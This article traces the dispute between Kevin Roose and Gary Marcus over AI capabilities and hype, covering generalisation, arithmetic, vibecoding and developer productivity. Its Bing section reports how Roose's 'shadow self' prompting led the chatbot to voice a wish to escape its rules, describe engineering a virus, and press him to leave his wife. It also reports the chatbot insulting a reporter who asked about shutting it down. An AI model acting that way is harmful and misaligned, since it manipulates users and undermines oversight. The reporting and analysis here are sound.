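# Kevin Roose and Gary Marcus on AI capabilities and hype, 2023 to 2026

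## The columnist, the cognitive scientist and what divides them

Kevin Roose is a technology columnist at *The New York Times*. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur who writes the newsletter *Marcus on AI*. Roose has argued since 2022 that AI is improving faster than most people realise. Marcus holds that the AI systems people are excited about are unreliable because of how they are designed, and he has repeatedly accused Roose of passing on the industry's claims without testing them. Roose does not appear to have answered Marcus by name in print, but Casey Newton, his co-host on the Times podcast *Hard Fork*, wrote an essay against AI sceptics with Marcus as its main target. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*.

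### How language models work

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, developers feed it text, have it predict the next word or word fragment (a "token"), and adjust the parameters so that the right token becomes slightly more probable. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. The trained model answers a question by predicting one token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating the process.

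Nothing in that loop checks whether the resulting sentence is true. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above search results, cited an April Fool's joke about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact.

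For years, developers improved these models mainly by scaling them, which meant using more data, computing power and parameters without a new design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, found that prediction improves in a regular way as those inputs grow, and called the pattern "scaling laws". A second method became prominent in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make o1 reason in a more focused way.

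Marcus's case rests on generalisation, which means applying a rule correctly to cases unlike those seen in training. He described an early demonstration to the interviewer Leah Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers that were not in the training data, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example had a 1 in the last place. A person who had understood the rule "copy the input" would have copied odd numbers just as easily.

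### Roose's case for paying attention

Roose writes the Times column *The Shift* and has written *Futureproof*, a book about living with automation. In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (August 2022), published three months before ChatGPT appeared, he set out the view he has expressed throughout his work since.

Roose had spent several days with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which made pictures four times as detailed as the previous year's version had. He pointed to AlphaFold, a system from Google's DeepMind that had predicted the structures of nearly all of the 200 million known proteins. He had used GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, to write a book review for the Times, and doubted that his editors would have suspected it. More than a million people had signed up for Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk analyst at the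 funder Open Philanthropy, had raised her estimate of the chance of "transformational" AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. She meant AI able to cause changes as large as the loss of most white-collar office jobs.

These items differ in weight as evidence. AlphaFold's predictions were a scientific result that biologists could check. Copilot sign-ups measure interest, not how often the code worked, and Cotra's figure is one careful person's judgement. Roose acknowledged racist chatbots and faulty self-driving cars. He also reported the sceptics' view that language models are "glorified parrots", and told readers he was not asking them to take a side, only to watch developments more closely.

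Roose asked politicians and regulators to get first-hand experience of AI so that they would not repeat their late and confused response to social media. He asked companies to explain their systems without playing down the risks, and said that if they would not, their engineers should go directly to policymakers and journalists. He also asked reporters to give up science-fiction shorthand such as Skynet and HAL 9000, which he admitted using himself, and promised to cover AI "without resorting to hyperbole or Hollywood tropes".

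### Marcus's case against relying on scale

Marcus came to AI through the study of children's language. In the early 1990s, he and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that children learn irregular past tenses by similarity to words they know, but form regular ones with a rule that works on any verb. Errors such as "goed" were part of the evidence in that debate. The neural networks of the day could imitate the first process but not the second. Marcus wrote in *Math is hard* that the same weakness remained thirty years later.

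His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) turned this into a general theory. Its first chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, makes three claims about the human mind. People represent relations between variables, so that "ducks like to swim" covers ducks they have never met. They represent structure, so that a book on a table differs from a table on a book. And they distinguish individuals from kinds, such as Felix from cats in general. Marcus wrote that the neural networks he examined could all in principle represent abstract relations between variables, though only some did. He did not argue there that neural networks could never do these three things, so a network that learns a rule does not by itself refute him.

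Marcus also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and the robotics firm Robust.AI. In March 2022 he wrote his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, for the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, including LLMs. In the essay he made three objections to scaling. The scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. They were observed trends that might stop, as the long trend of ever cheaper computer chips had arguably slowed. And larger models were already improving less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than on fluency.

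Marcus cited systems that failed on something slightly new. When he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. In a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, a program built from hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. Marcus concluded that AI needs neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic.

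Marcus's essay came five months before Roose's column, and the two use some of the same examples. Marcus mentioned a New York Times book review featuring GPT-3, apparently the one Roose was proud of, and called such things cute but always in need of human editing. He also counted AlphaFold, the strongest item in Roose's list, as a hybrid of symbols and deep learning, and therefore as evidence that deep learning needs help.

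### Four missing abilities

Marcus gave the fullest short statement of the technical case in March 2025 in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, a reply to Klein, another Times journalist who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. Klein's guest had defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can do. Marcus listed four abilities that such a system needs and that LLMs, in his view, lack. He stressed that each must be reliable, meaning that the system gets that kind of task right every time.

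The first ability is to generalise an abstraction to new cases, however little they resemble the training data. The odd-and-even problem is a failure of this ability, and Marcus cited work by Apple researchers on formal reasoning as new evidence of it.

The second is to reason over abstractions once a system has them. Marcus's evidence was the unpredictable errors that LLMs still made. Hoffmann had asked him about an example from his earlier writing, river-crossing puzzles, in which a traveller must ferry passengers across under restrictions. Models produced plans that resembled the familiar solution but included absurd extra steps. Marcus says this happens because the model has only patterns in text about men and boats, and no working representation of either.

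The third is to keep track of individuals and their properties. A database does this by holding a separate record for each person, so one person's birthplace cannot end up in another's entry. A language model instead stores what it learned about everyone in the same parameters, and Marcus blames this for hallucination. He saw a similar problem in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, where objects sometimes failed to persist.

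The fourth is to understand complex syntax and meaning. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, a study Marcus co-wrote with Murphy, Leivada and others, tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. The model passed some basic tests that depend on the surface of a text, such as the well-known question about the letters in "strawberry", but failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure.

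Marcus wrote that this list was exactly the one in *The Algebraic Mind*, and that in a quarter of a century no one had found a principled solution to any item. (The book's first chapter makes three claims, not four, though they cover much the same problems.) The argument is weakest where it infers a missing mechanism from errors. A system can make mistakes because it lacks a rule or because it applies the rule inconsistently, and arithmetic is a better test of which than a list of mistakes.

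### Multiplying long numbers

The school method of multiplication has a few rules: multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, put the results in the right columns, add them up and carry. For 47 × 36, that gives 6 × 47 = 282 and 30 × 47 = 1,410, which add to 1,692. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 one-digit products instead of four, but the rules are the same, so a program that follows them is as accurate at 20 digits as at two.

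Marcus reproduced a graph of results on the task for o1-mini, a smaller version of o1. Each cell in the grid represented a pair of number lengths, and red cells, such as 20 digits by 19, marked failures. "On a good scientific calculator, every single number would be in green," he wrote. He did not name the study, but the graph fits tests by Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo. In late 2024 Deng reported, in the university's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math*, that o1 did poorly beyond nine digits and that the earlier GPT-4o had done poorly even with four. Deng observed that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten.

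Marcus anticipated the reply that people make arithmetic errors too. He wrote that he chose arithmetic because it tests generalisation directly. Companies keep their training data secret, so in most fields nobody can tell whether a model produced a good answer by applying a rule or by "regurgitation", his word for close repetition of training material. But no training set contains every pair of 20-digit numbers. He conceded that o1 did better than GPT-4o, but suspected that OpenAI had trained it specially on mathematics.

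Other research supports him on how ordinary models multiply. Gambardella and colleagues, whose work appears in the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), found that models could often get the first digit of a product right but the last digit wrong. With the school method, the last digit is the easy one because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Rough estimation can give the first digit, so the pattern looks much more like approximation than a step-by-step procedure.

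However, the cause may be the training rather than neural networks as such. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes experiments in which small models with two to twelve layers all got fewer than 1 per cent of four-digit multiplications right after standard training. The middle digits of a product depend on digits scattered across both numbers and on earlier carries, and the models did not learn to keep track of these. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), the paper behind that account, reports that a model of the same general type did learn these connections under a different training method. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), reinforcement learning with written-out steps took some small models from almost no correct answers to 100 per cent.

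Larger models have improved too. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without extended reasoning did very poorly on multiplication, while reasoning models did better but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. In June 2026 the programmer sanand0 reported in *LLM Mental Math* that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had answered all 35 questions correctly in an informal test that went up to multiplying two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but its answer key was wrong at the time because of a rounding error, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The problem was also 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, a pattern that could well have appeared in the models' training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found weaker results, with leading models staying above 50 per cent through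 eight digits and every model tested failing at 15.

Tools largely remove the difficulty. According to a discussion at Understanding AI, even GPT-4o could write a short Python program, run it and return the result. Python multiplies whole numbers of any ordinary length exactly. Tools can also help a model extend a procedure it has learned. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), small models trained to use tools on numbers of up to 20 digits could then multiply numbers of up to 1,000 digits.

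Both men can claim some support here. A language model that uses a separate program for arithmetic is a hybrid of the sort Marcus recommends, and its success is little evidence that the model itself understands multiplication. But someone who wants the product of two long numbers gets the right answer, and Roose's columns are about what people can do with these systems.

### Six questions for journalists

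Marcus and Davis had already set out how they thought reporters should judge such systems in their book *Rebooting AI* (2019), which argues that AI had succeeded mainly in closed worlds with fixed rules and offers questions for readers to ask about AI news. Marcus's essay *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, adapted from the book, begins with a Newsweek headline saying that robots could now read better than humans and that millions of jobs were at risk. Microsoft's program had only taken a test in which the text spelled out every answer. If the text said that Chloe went to pet a cat, the program could not have worked out that she had seen the cat.

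The questions are these:

1. Without the rhetoric, what did the system actually do?
2. How general is the result? A program that reads fiction may not be able to read the news.
3. Is there a demonstration that outsiders can try with their own examples?
4. If the system is better than humans, which humans, and by how much? Professors and bored, badly paid online workers set very different standards.
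5. How far does success at this task take us towards genuine AI?
6. How robust is the system? A car trained in daylight may fail at night or in snow.

Roose's 2022 column answers some of these questions better than others. He had tried DALL-E 2 with odd prompts of his own, such as a sailboat knitted from blue yarn, which partly answers the third question. He wrote that the results were "often" astonishingly realistic but did not indicate how often they were not, so a reader could not answer the sixth. In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose* (March 2025), Marcus asked the second question about a later Roose column on writing software with AI. He called that question the most important in the field.

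## February 2023: Roose's two Bing columns and Marcus's response

Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new Bing included a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model and could search the web before answering. Microsoft opened it to a small group of testers, including Roose. He wrote two columns about it in nine days and changed his mind between them.

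### The first column

Roose's column of 8 February, *Bing (Yes, Bing) Just Made Search Interesting Again* (2023), began with his memory of first using Google. He had felt "a similar sense of awe" that week with Bing, and he made it the default search engine on his desktop computer. Newser quoted his closing remark that Google would "have to fight to get me back".

Roose also reported errors, one of which Marcus repeated in a reply he posted the same day, *Oops! How Google bombed, while doing pretty much exactly the same thing* (2023). Asked how many eggs a dollar buys if a dozen cost $0.24, Bing answered 100. The correct answer is 50, because each egg costs 2 cents.

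Roose reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in a joint interview that they expected such mistakes to be "ironed out over time". Roose added that fixating on the tools' failures "risks missing what's so amazing about what they get right".

### Marcus's reply the same day

Marcus began with the contrast between Microsoft and Google. Google had just shown its own chatbot, Bard, which got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in a recorded demonstration. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. Both companies had shown unfinished prototypes within a day of each other, Marcus wrote, with similar technology and similar bugs, yet the press treated one as a revolution and the other as a disaster. Neither had put its product through a full scientific review, so nobody could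 say which was more reliable. (Roose had at least used Bing himself.)

He then asked why anyone should accept the companies' word that the errors would go away. People had told him much the same about driverless cars in 2016, and seven years and roughly $100 billion later the errors were still there. He also listed Facebook's assistant M, IBM's Watson for cancer care and Google's Duplex, which had all impressed people in demonstrations and then achieved little. These failures give a reporter a reason to ask for more than the word of two executives with a product to sell, though they don't show how often AI demonstrations fail, since the list leaves out the ones that led to good products.

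Marcus argued that scaling had made the models' writing "more and more authoritative-sounding, but not more and more truthful". He blamed a problem he had raised in *The Algebraic Mind*, that models lose track of which facts belong together when they compress their training text. He gave no measurements. He thought the problem would eventually be solved, possibly after "some important fresh discoveries", and asked whether that would take weeks or decades. So he and the executives disagreed mainly about how long a solution would take and whether it needed new ideas.

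More errors came to light within days. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Bing had invented financial figures when comparing companies in Microsoft's launch demonstration. He called that close to a worst case for a search engine. He also described a user who asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023, but insisted that a film due on 16 December 2022 had not come out yet. Thurrott's *Liar (Premium)* added that the presenter at the launch had played recorded clips of Bing instead of using it live, and accused Roose of getting this wrong.

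The journalism researcher Nick Diakopoulos asked the chatbot about major recent news stories. *AI #1*, a roundup of that week's events, reports that 7 of the chatbot's 15 answers contained inaccurate information, usually wrong details mixed in with correct ones. Some answers cited news articles that did not support their claims. The sample was small, and recent news is a hard subject for a language model, but this was the kind of test Marcus wanted, and anyone with access to the chatbot could have run it.

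When Microsoft launched the new Bing, its vice president Yusuf Mehdi called it "the next generation of search and browsing". By 15 February, as GeekWire noted, the Bing team had written that it was not a replacement for a search engine. Around the same time Marcus posted *The rise and fall of Microsoft's new Bing*, which set Roose's praise beside users' complaints. He recalled that Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, after 16 hours, and wondered how long Bing would last.

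### Two hours with "Sydney"

On the evening of 14 February, Roose spent two hours trying to find the chatbot's limits. He described the conversation two days later in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, and the Times published the whole transcript.

Roose began by asking the chatbot about its name and its rules. He then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that a person hides. The chatbot replied that it did not know whether it had one. Roose asked it to imagine one and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It first asked him to remember that this was "just an experiment", then wrote about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive. When he pressed it about extreme acts, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A safety filter then appeared to delete the message.

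After about an hour the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it during development, and that it was in love with Roose. It told him repeatedly that he did not love his wife. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then went back to declaring its love.

Roose wrote that he had changed his mind about Bing, and that the chatbot in its current form was "not ready for human contact". He no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these AI models. He now feared that they would learn to influence people, sometimes persuading them to do harmful things, and might eventually be able to carry out dangerous acts themselves.

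The conversation is weak evidence for that fear, because Roose had asked for dark answers and the chatbot did not persuade him of anything. He acknowledged that he had pushed it in ways most users would not, that it could not carry out anything it described, and that it was not sentient. He suggested it might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. Others found the episode less mysterious. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) argued that the chatbot had behaved much as machine-learning engineers would expect. A confession is a likely continuation of an hour of talk about secret desires, and *AI #1* called the "shadow self" passage a very good response to what Roose had asked for.

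Still, the chatbot could turn hostile with much less encouragement. Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien asked it whether Microsoft should shut it down because of its inaccuracies. It insulted his looks and compared him to Hitler, he told NPR's Bobby Allyn in *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*. Mehdi told Allyn that such cases were "a handful of examples out of many, many thousands" and that Microsoft had not quite predicted that people would use the chatbot this way.

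### Marcus on why Bing misbehaved

In *Why is Bing so reckless?*, Marcus asked why the training that protected ChatGPT had not worked for Bing, which seemed to be a close relative. ChatGPT rarely behaved as Bing had unless users deliberately tricked it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers then train the model to give answers that the raters would prefer.

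Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had suggested four possibilities, and Marcus added a fifth:

1. Bing ran on a new model, perhaps GPT-4, with no such protection.
2. Microsoft had a filter but found it too annoying for a search engine.
3. Microsoft switched the filter off for the limited release, to learn what could go wrong.
4. Microsoft thought that written instructions to the model would be enough, and did not foresee how they could fail.
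5. Microsoft put OpenAI's existing RLHF on top of a newer model, and it did not work there.

Marcus supported his own suggestion with an older example. DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, set records but failed when the paddle in Breakout was moved up a few pixels. If safety training was equally fragile, he argued, companies might have to redo it for every new model, with no guarantee that any new version would be safe. This applies his argument about generalisation to behaviour instead of arithmetic. One detail fits poorly, because RLHF changes the parameters of the model it trains, so a company cannot simply move it to another model. The company can reuse the human ratings, or a scoring program trained on them, and those might suit a new model badly.

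Marcus compared the release with medicine, where companies must test a drug before the public takes it. He called on Congress to find out what had happened and to start restricting chatbots, especially where they could cause emotional or physical injury. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation in July 2023, when he argued for stronger regulation in Senate testimony.

Marcus then criticised Roose's first column, the one about awe, but not the Sydney column, which had helped to expose the problem. "Clearly, he had not poked hard enough," he wrote of the first. He also objected that Roose had not checked with sceptics such as Marcus or the AI researchers Margaret Mitchell and Melanie Mitchell. He repeated the six questions for journalists from *Rebooting AI* and added a seventh, on whether a system's guardrails are adequate.

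The charge is partly fair. Roose had tested Bing and reported an obvious mistake it made, and he could hardly have foreseen a declaration of love. But he could have checked the figures in Microsoft's demonstration using only the companies' published accounts. There had also been warnings about the chatbot's behaviour. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists a forum post from November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, in which a user in India complained that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Roose's second column did not follow the advice about sceptics either. The only interview it reports is with Scott, who called the conversation "part of the learning process".

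### What came out later

On the day OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of it for five weeks, GeekWire reported. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had gone ahead with adding the model to Bing even though OpenAI had urged it to slow down. OpenAI had warned that the model needed more training and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time, according to TheWrap's summary, *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*.

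Both reports fit the explanation that *AI #1* had considered most likely in February. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed that Microsoft had taken a GPT-4 model and, in a rush to beat Google, trained it on sample conversations without RLHF. Training on samples is quicker and simpler than RLHF, which is hard to get right. A model trained only to imitate conversations will also imitate unpleasant ones once a conversation starts to resemble them. Each strange reply then becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the next is likely to be stranger. Web search could make this worse by bringing in news stories about Sydney's outbursts.

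Neither report proves that Microsoft skipped RLHF, and neither rules out Marcus's idea that Microsoft tried it and failed. But they make a hurried release of an undertrained model the best explanation. If so, Sydney resulted mostly from Microsoft's decision and is weaker evidence of what language models can never do.

Microsoft's first remedy also fits Gwern's account, because a short conversation has less time to drift. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply, and set a daily limit of 50 turns. Days later it raised the limits to six and 60, according to The Drum's *In the aftermath of Bing and Bard controversies*. It later allowed 30 turns per conversation.

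### Errors, an "AI winter" and Roose's second thoughts

Scott and Altman were right that companies could deal with the erratic personality. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* (February 2024), Roose wrote that he had tested dozens of chatbots and found nothing close to Sydney. Companies had used RLHF and similar methods to make them predictable, and he now complained that most were bland and too quick to refuse requests. He thought Microsoft had been right to restrain Sydney, but regretted that his column had fed such a strong backlash. He did not mention Marcus or his own first column.

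False statements proved much harder to remove, as Marcus had expected. In February 2025, two years after Scott and Altman's assurance, Google's AI Overview was still presenting the April Fools' joke about microscopic bees as fact. This single error shows that one of the richest companies in the industry had not fixed the problem, but it does not show how often such summaries are wrong or whether the rate has fallen since Diakopoulos's test.

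Marcus had also suggested that if hallucinations persisted, people might tire of chat-based search and return to traditional search. Instead, Google put AI-generated answers at the top of its regular search results.

On 16 February, the day of the Sydney column, Marcus asked whether three failures could together bring on another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse. Tesla had just recalled its self-driving software, Alphabet's shares had fallen the week before, and Bing was in trouble. Marcus denied that these were separate problems, writing that all three showed that nobody can build AI for the real world from large amounts of data and deep learning alone.

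No AI winter followed. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next month, and Microsoft kept its chatbot, renamed it Copilot and was still updating it in October 2026. Marcus had asked a question rather than made a firm prediction, but his reasoning assumed that unreliable products would drive customers away. Many customers found uses in which they could tolerate or catch the errors. By early 2024, Roose wrote, chatbots were summarising documents, debugging code and helping students with homework, but he called this "certainly not the AI revolution we were promised".

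## Can people who do not code build software with AI? The dispute of early 2025

Roose cannot write Python, JavaScript or C++, but by early 2025 he had spent several months making software by "vibecoding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI model write the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had popularised the word that February. Roose described the results in *Not a Coder?*, a column The New York Times (2025) published on 27 February and The Irish Times reprinted a week later.

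### What Roose built

Roose had made a tool that transcribes and summarises long podcasts, a searchable database of his social media bookmarks, and a website that checks whether a piece of furniture will fit in his car. He called these "software for one", meaning small programs for problems in his own life, with few features and no real market. He wrote that some of them "only sort of work".

His main example was LunchBox Buddy, an app that suggests a school lunch for his son based on a photo of the fridge. He typed a description of it into Bolt, one of several services that turn such descriptions into working programs. Bolt split the task into parts, generated a basic web page, chose an image-recognition tool to identify the food, and wrote a procedure for recommending meals. It asked him to decide some details, such as whether to list nutritional facts. When it got stuck, it tried to fix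 its code or went back and tried another method. The app was ready after about ten minutes and suggested a turkey sandwich.

Other projects went worse. Roose had struggled for weeks to build an "inbox autopilot" that would answer his email in his style. He had trouble connecting his programs to Google Photos and Apple's Voice Memos. When he made a website for a local tyre shop, the AI invented customer reviews for the testimonials page. When he tried to turn a long story into an interactive site, the AI left out half the text. He concluded that vibecoding still needed a human nearby and was "probably best for hobby projects, not essential tasks".

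That is a modest claim, but Roose also made bigger ones, for which a lunch app is very little evidence. He wrote that amateurs could now build products that "would have previously required teams of engineers", and that the restriction to hobby projects might not last much longer. He noted that many companies were working on agents that could fully replace human programmers. He also cited AI's scores in programming competitions and a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code.

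### Marcus's objections

Marcus replied on 2 March in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*. He called the column brilliantly written and said it read like marketing for AI companies. (He also couldn't get the Times's demonstration of the app to work on his iPad.)

Marcus first objected that the AI might be regurgitating existing code. Programs that propose recipes from a photo of a fridge already existed, and he quickly found one called Deep-food on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The models behind Bolt had presumably trained on it or on something similar. If so, LunchBox Buddy showed only that AI can reproduce familiar code, and Marcus thought Roose "seriously negligent" for not asking about this.

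Roose should have asked. But someone who wants a lunch app doesn't care whether the code is original, so the objection barely weakens the claim about hobby projects. It matters a lot for the claim about replacing engineers, who are often paid to build things that don't exist yet. The existence of a similar project on GitHub also doesn't prove that the model copied it.

Researchers at Berkeley ran a much better test in December 2026. They took 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, and asked AI agents to write something better within five hours and without internet access. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 28 of the 48. The models may well have seen some of the papers in training, but a model that only remembered the deleted code could match the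 original but not beat it, so regurgitation is a poor explanation for most of these successes.

Marcus next objected that the last 20 per cent of a task is often far harder than the first 80. Driverless cars had been stuck at that stage for decades. Marcus wrote that Roose had admitted the tools were buggy but had never seriously considered that the bugs might be hard to remove, just as he had underestimated hallucinations in 2023. For a lunch suggestion, 80 per cent may be enough. Roose's email tool supports Marcus's point better, because a program that answers most messages well and a few disastrously is useless.

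The objection that bears most directly on Roose's modest claim concerns debugging and maintenance. Marcus argued that both are harder than writing code, and that a non-programmer has no way to do either. What would Roose do if the image recognition went wrong, or if a recipe needed more of an ingredient than the fridge contained? Marcus granted that such errors might not matter much in a lunch app, and that non-coders might get "very very narrow" programs to work. (He was slightly unfair in writing that Roose had, by his own admission, never written a line of code. Roose had mentioned building websites as a teenager.)

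Some vibecoders had this trouble. In August 2025 a user of Reddit's vibecoding forum, quoted by Willison (2025), complained of having to pay a developer whenever something broke: "i cant vibe my way through debugging". Roose's own experience improved, though. In January 2026 he described on *Hard Fork* how he had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a replacement for Pocket, a discontinued app for saving articles to read later. According to The Applied AI Observer's *Journalists Learn to Vibe Code* (2026), he built it in about two hours, with a browser extension, a mobile app and a link to his Kindle highlights. On the morning of the recording he asked Claude to add a feature that reads articles aloud, and it worked five minutes later. Adding a feature to a finished program is a small piece of maintenance, and he did it without reading the code. A harder test is whether such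 a program still works after two years, when the services it depends on have changed.

Roose does not appear to have replied to Marcus's post, so these later projects are the nearest thing to an answer.

### Experts, interviews and children

Marcus also blamed the Times for letting Roose publish without consulting experts. Roose had quoted Karpathy and Pichai but no independent programmer or researcher. A call to one might have alerted him to the existing fridge apps. This was a real fault in the reporting, but it has no bearing on whether Roose's apps worked.

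Marcus made the same complaint about *Hard Fork* after Roose and Newton interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote that they accepted essentially everything Amodei told them, and asked, "How can we say there no punches pulled, when no punches were even thrown?" He added that the hosts never told listeners how many working programmers were frustrated with Cursor, a popular AI code editor that ran partly on Anthropic's models.

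Marcus worried most that parents and teachers would read Roose and discourage children from learning to code, and that the United States would then lose its lead in software to China. He compared this with computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, as far as Marcus knew, AI had not replaced any radiologists.

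Roose had not advised anyone against learning to code, although his remark that a junior programmer might be "panicking" could discourage people from doing so. Others were reconsidering whether to recommend it. In 2021, the investor Tom Blomfield had told would-be founders to learn to code before anything else. By May 2025, he told WGBH (2025), he was no longer sure, because he thought AI would match the world's best programmers "very, very soon".

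### Does AI help professional programmers?

Marcus predicted that errors in AI-written code for professional software would "likely persist for decades", especially in genuinely new systems, and that big projects would need human software architects for at least another decade or two.

The first good evidence came four months later and favoured him. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) described a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, they were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI, usually Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent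 longer with AI.

These developers had the least to gain, since they knew their code thoroughly and could write it themselves. Roose could not write code, so the trial provides little evidence about him. But the experienced programmers got even the direction of the effect wrong, which should worry anyone who relies on testimonials, including the dozens Roose received from other amateurs.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that those ten finished tasks an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI, and the newcomers 4 per cent faster. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. The experiment had also become hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that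 would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. It concluded that developers were likely getting more help from AI than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

The leading AI companies now use these tools for most of their own programming. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The 88 per cent figure matters more for Marcus's forecast, because people can still decide what to build when AI writes nearly all the code.

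METR also examined Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding concerns research as a whole, not only code, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI coding tools merely waste experts' time.

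### Errors and architects

The best current measure of the remaining errors is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote its tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Grading centers on whether a maintainer would accept the AI's change into the project. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and other solutions earn points for each criterion they meet.

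At the launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra came second with 42.8 per cent. Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model was better at coding and had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise not have been feasible.

Cognition wrote that models had become very good at following long, careful specifications, but that software engineering by agents was still "far from solved". Models struggle to infer what a user wants, to respect unstated constraints, and to foresee the long-term effects of a change. A model may fix a bug where the user pointed it out but miss the same bug in a neighbouring part of the program. This is especially awkward for vibecoding, because an amateur can't write a careful specification and may not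 know that the neighbouring part exists.

Marcus has been right about errors so far, but his forecast that they will persist for decades was a safe one. It would come true even if AI made far fewer errors than people do, and forecasting a specific error rate would have been riskier. Human programmers make errors too. When Cognition's reviewers checked the original human solutions, they often found subtle faults, and one of the company's AI agents found a security hole in a published project.

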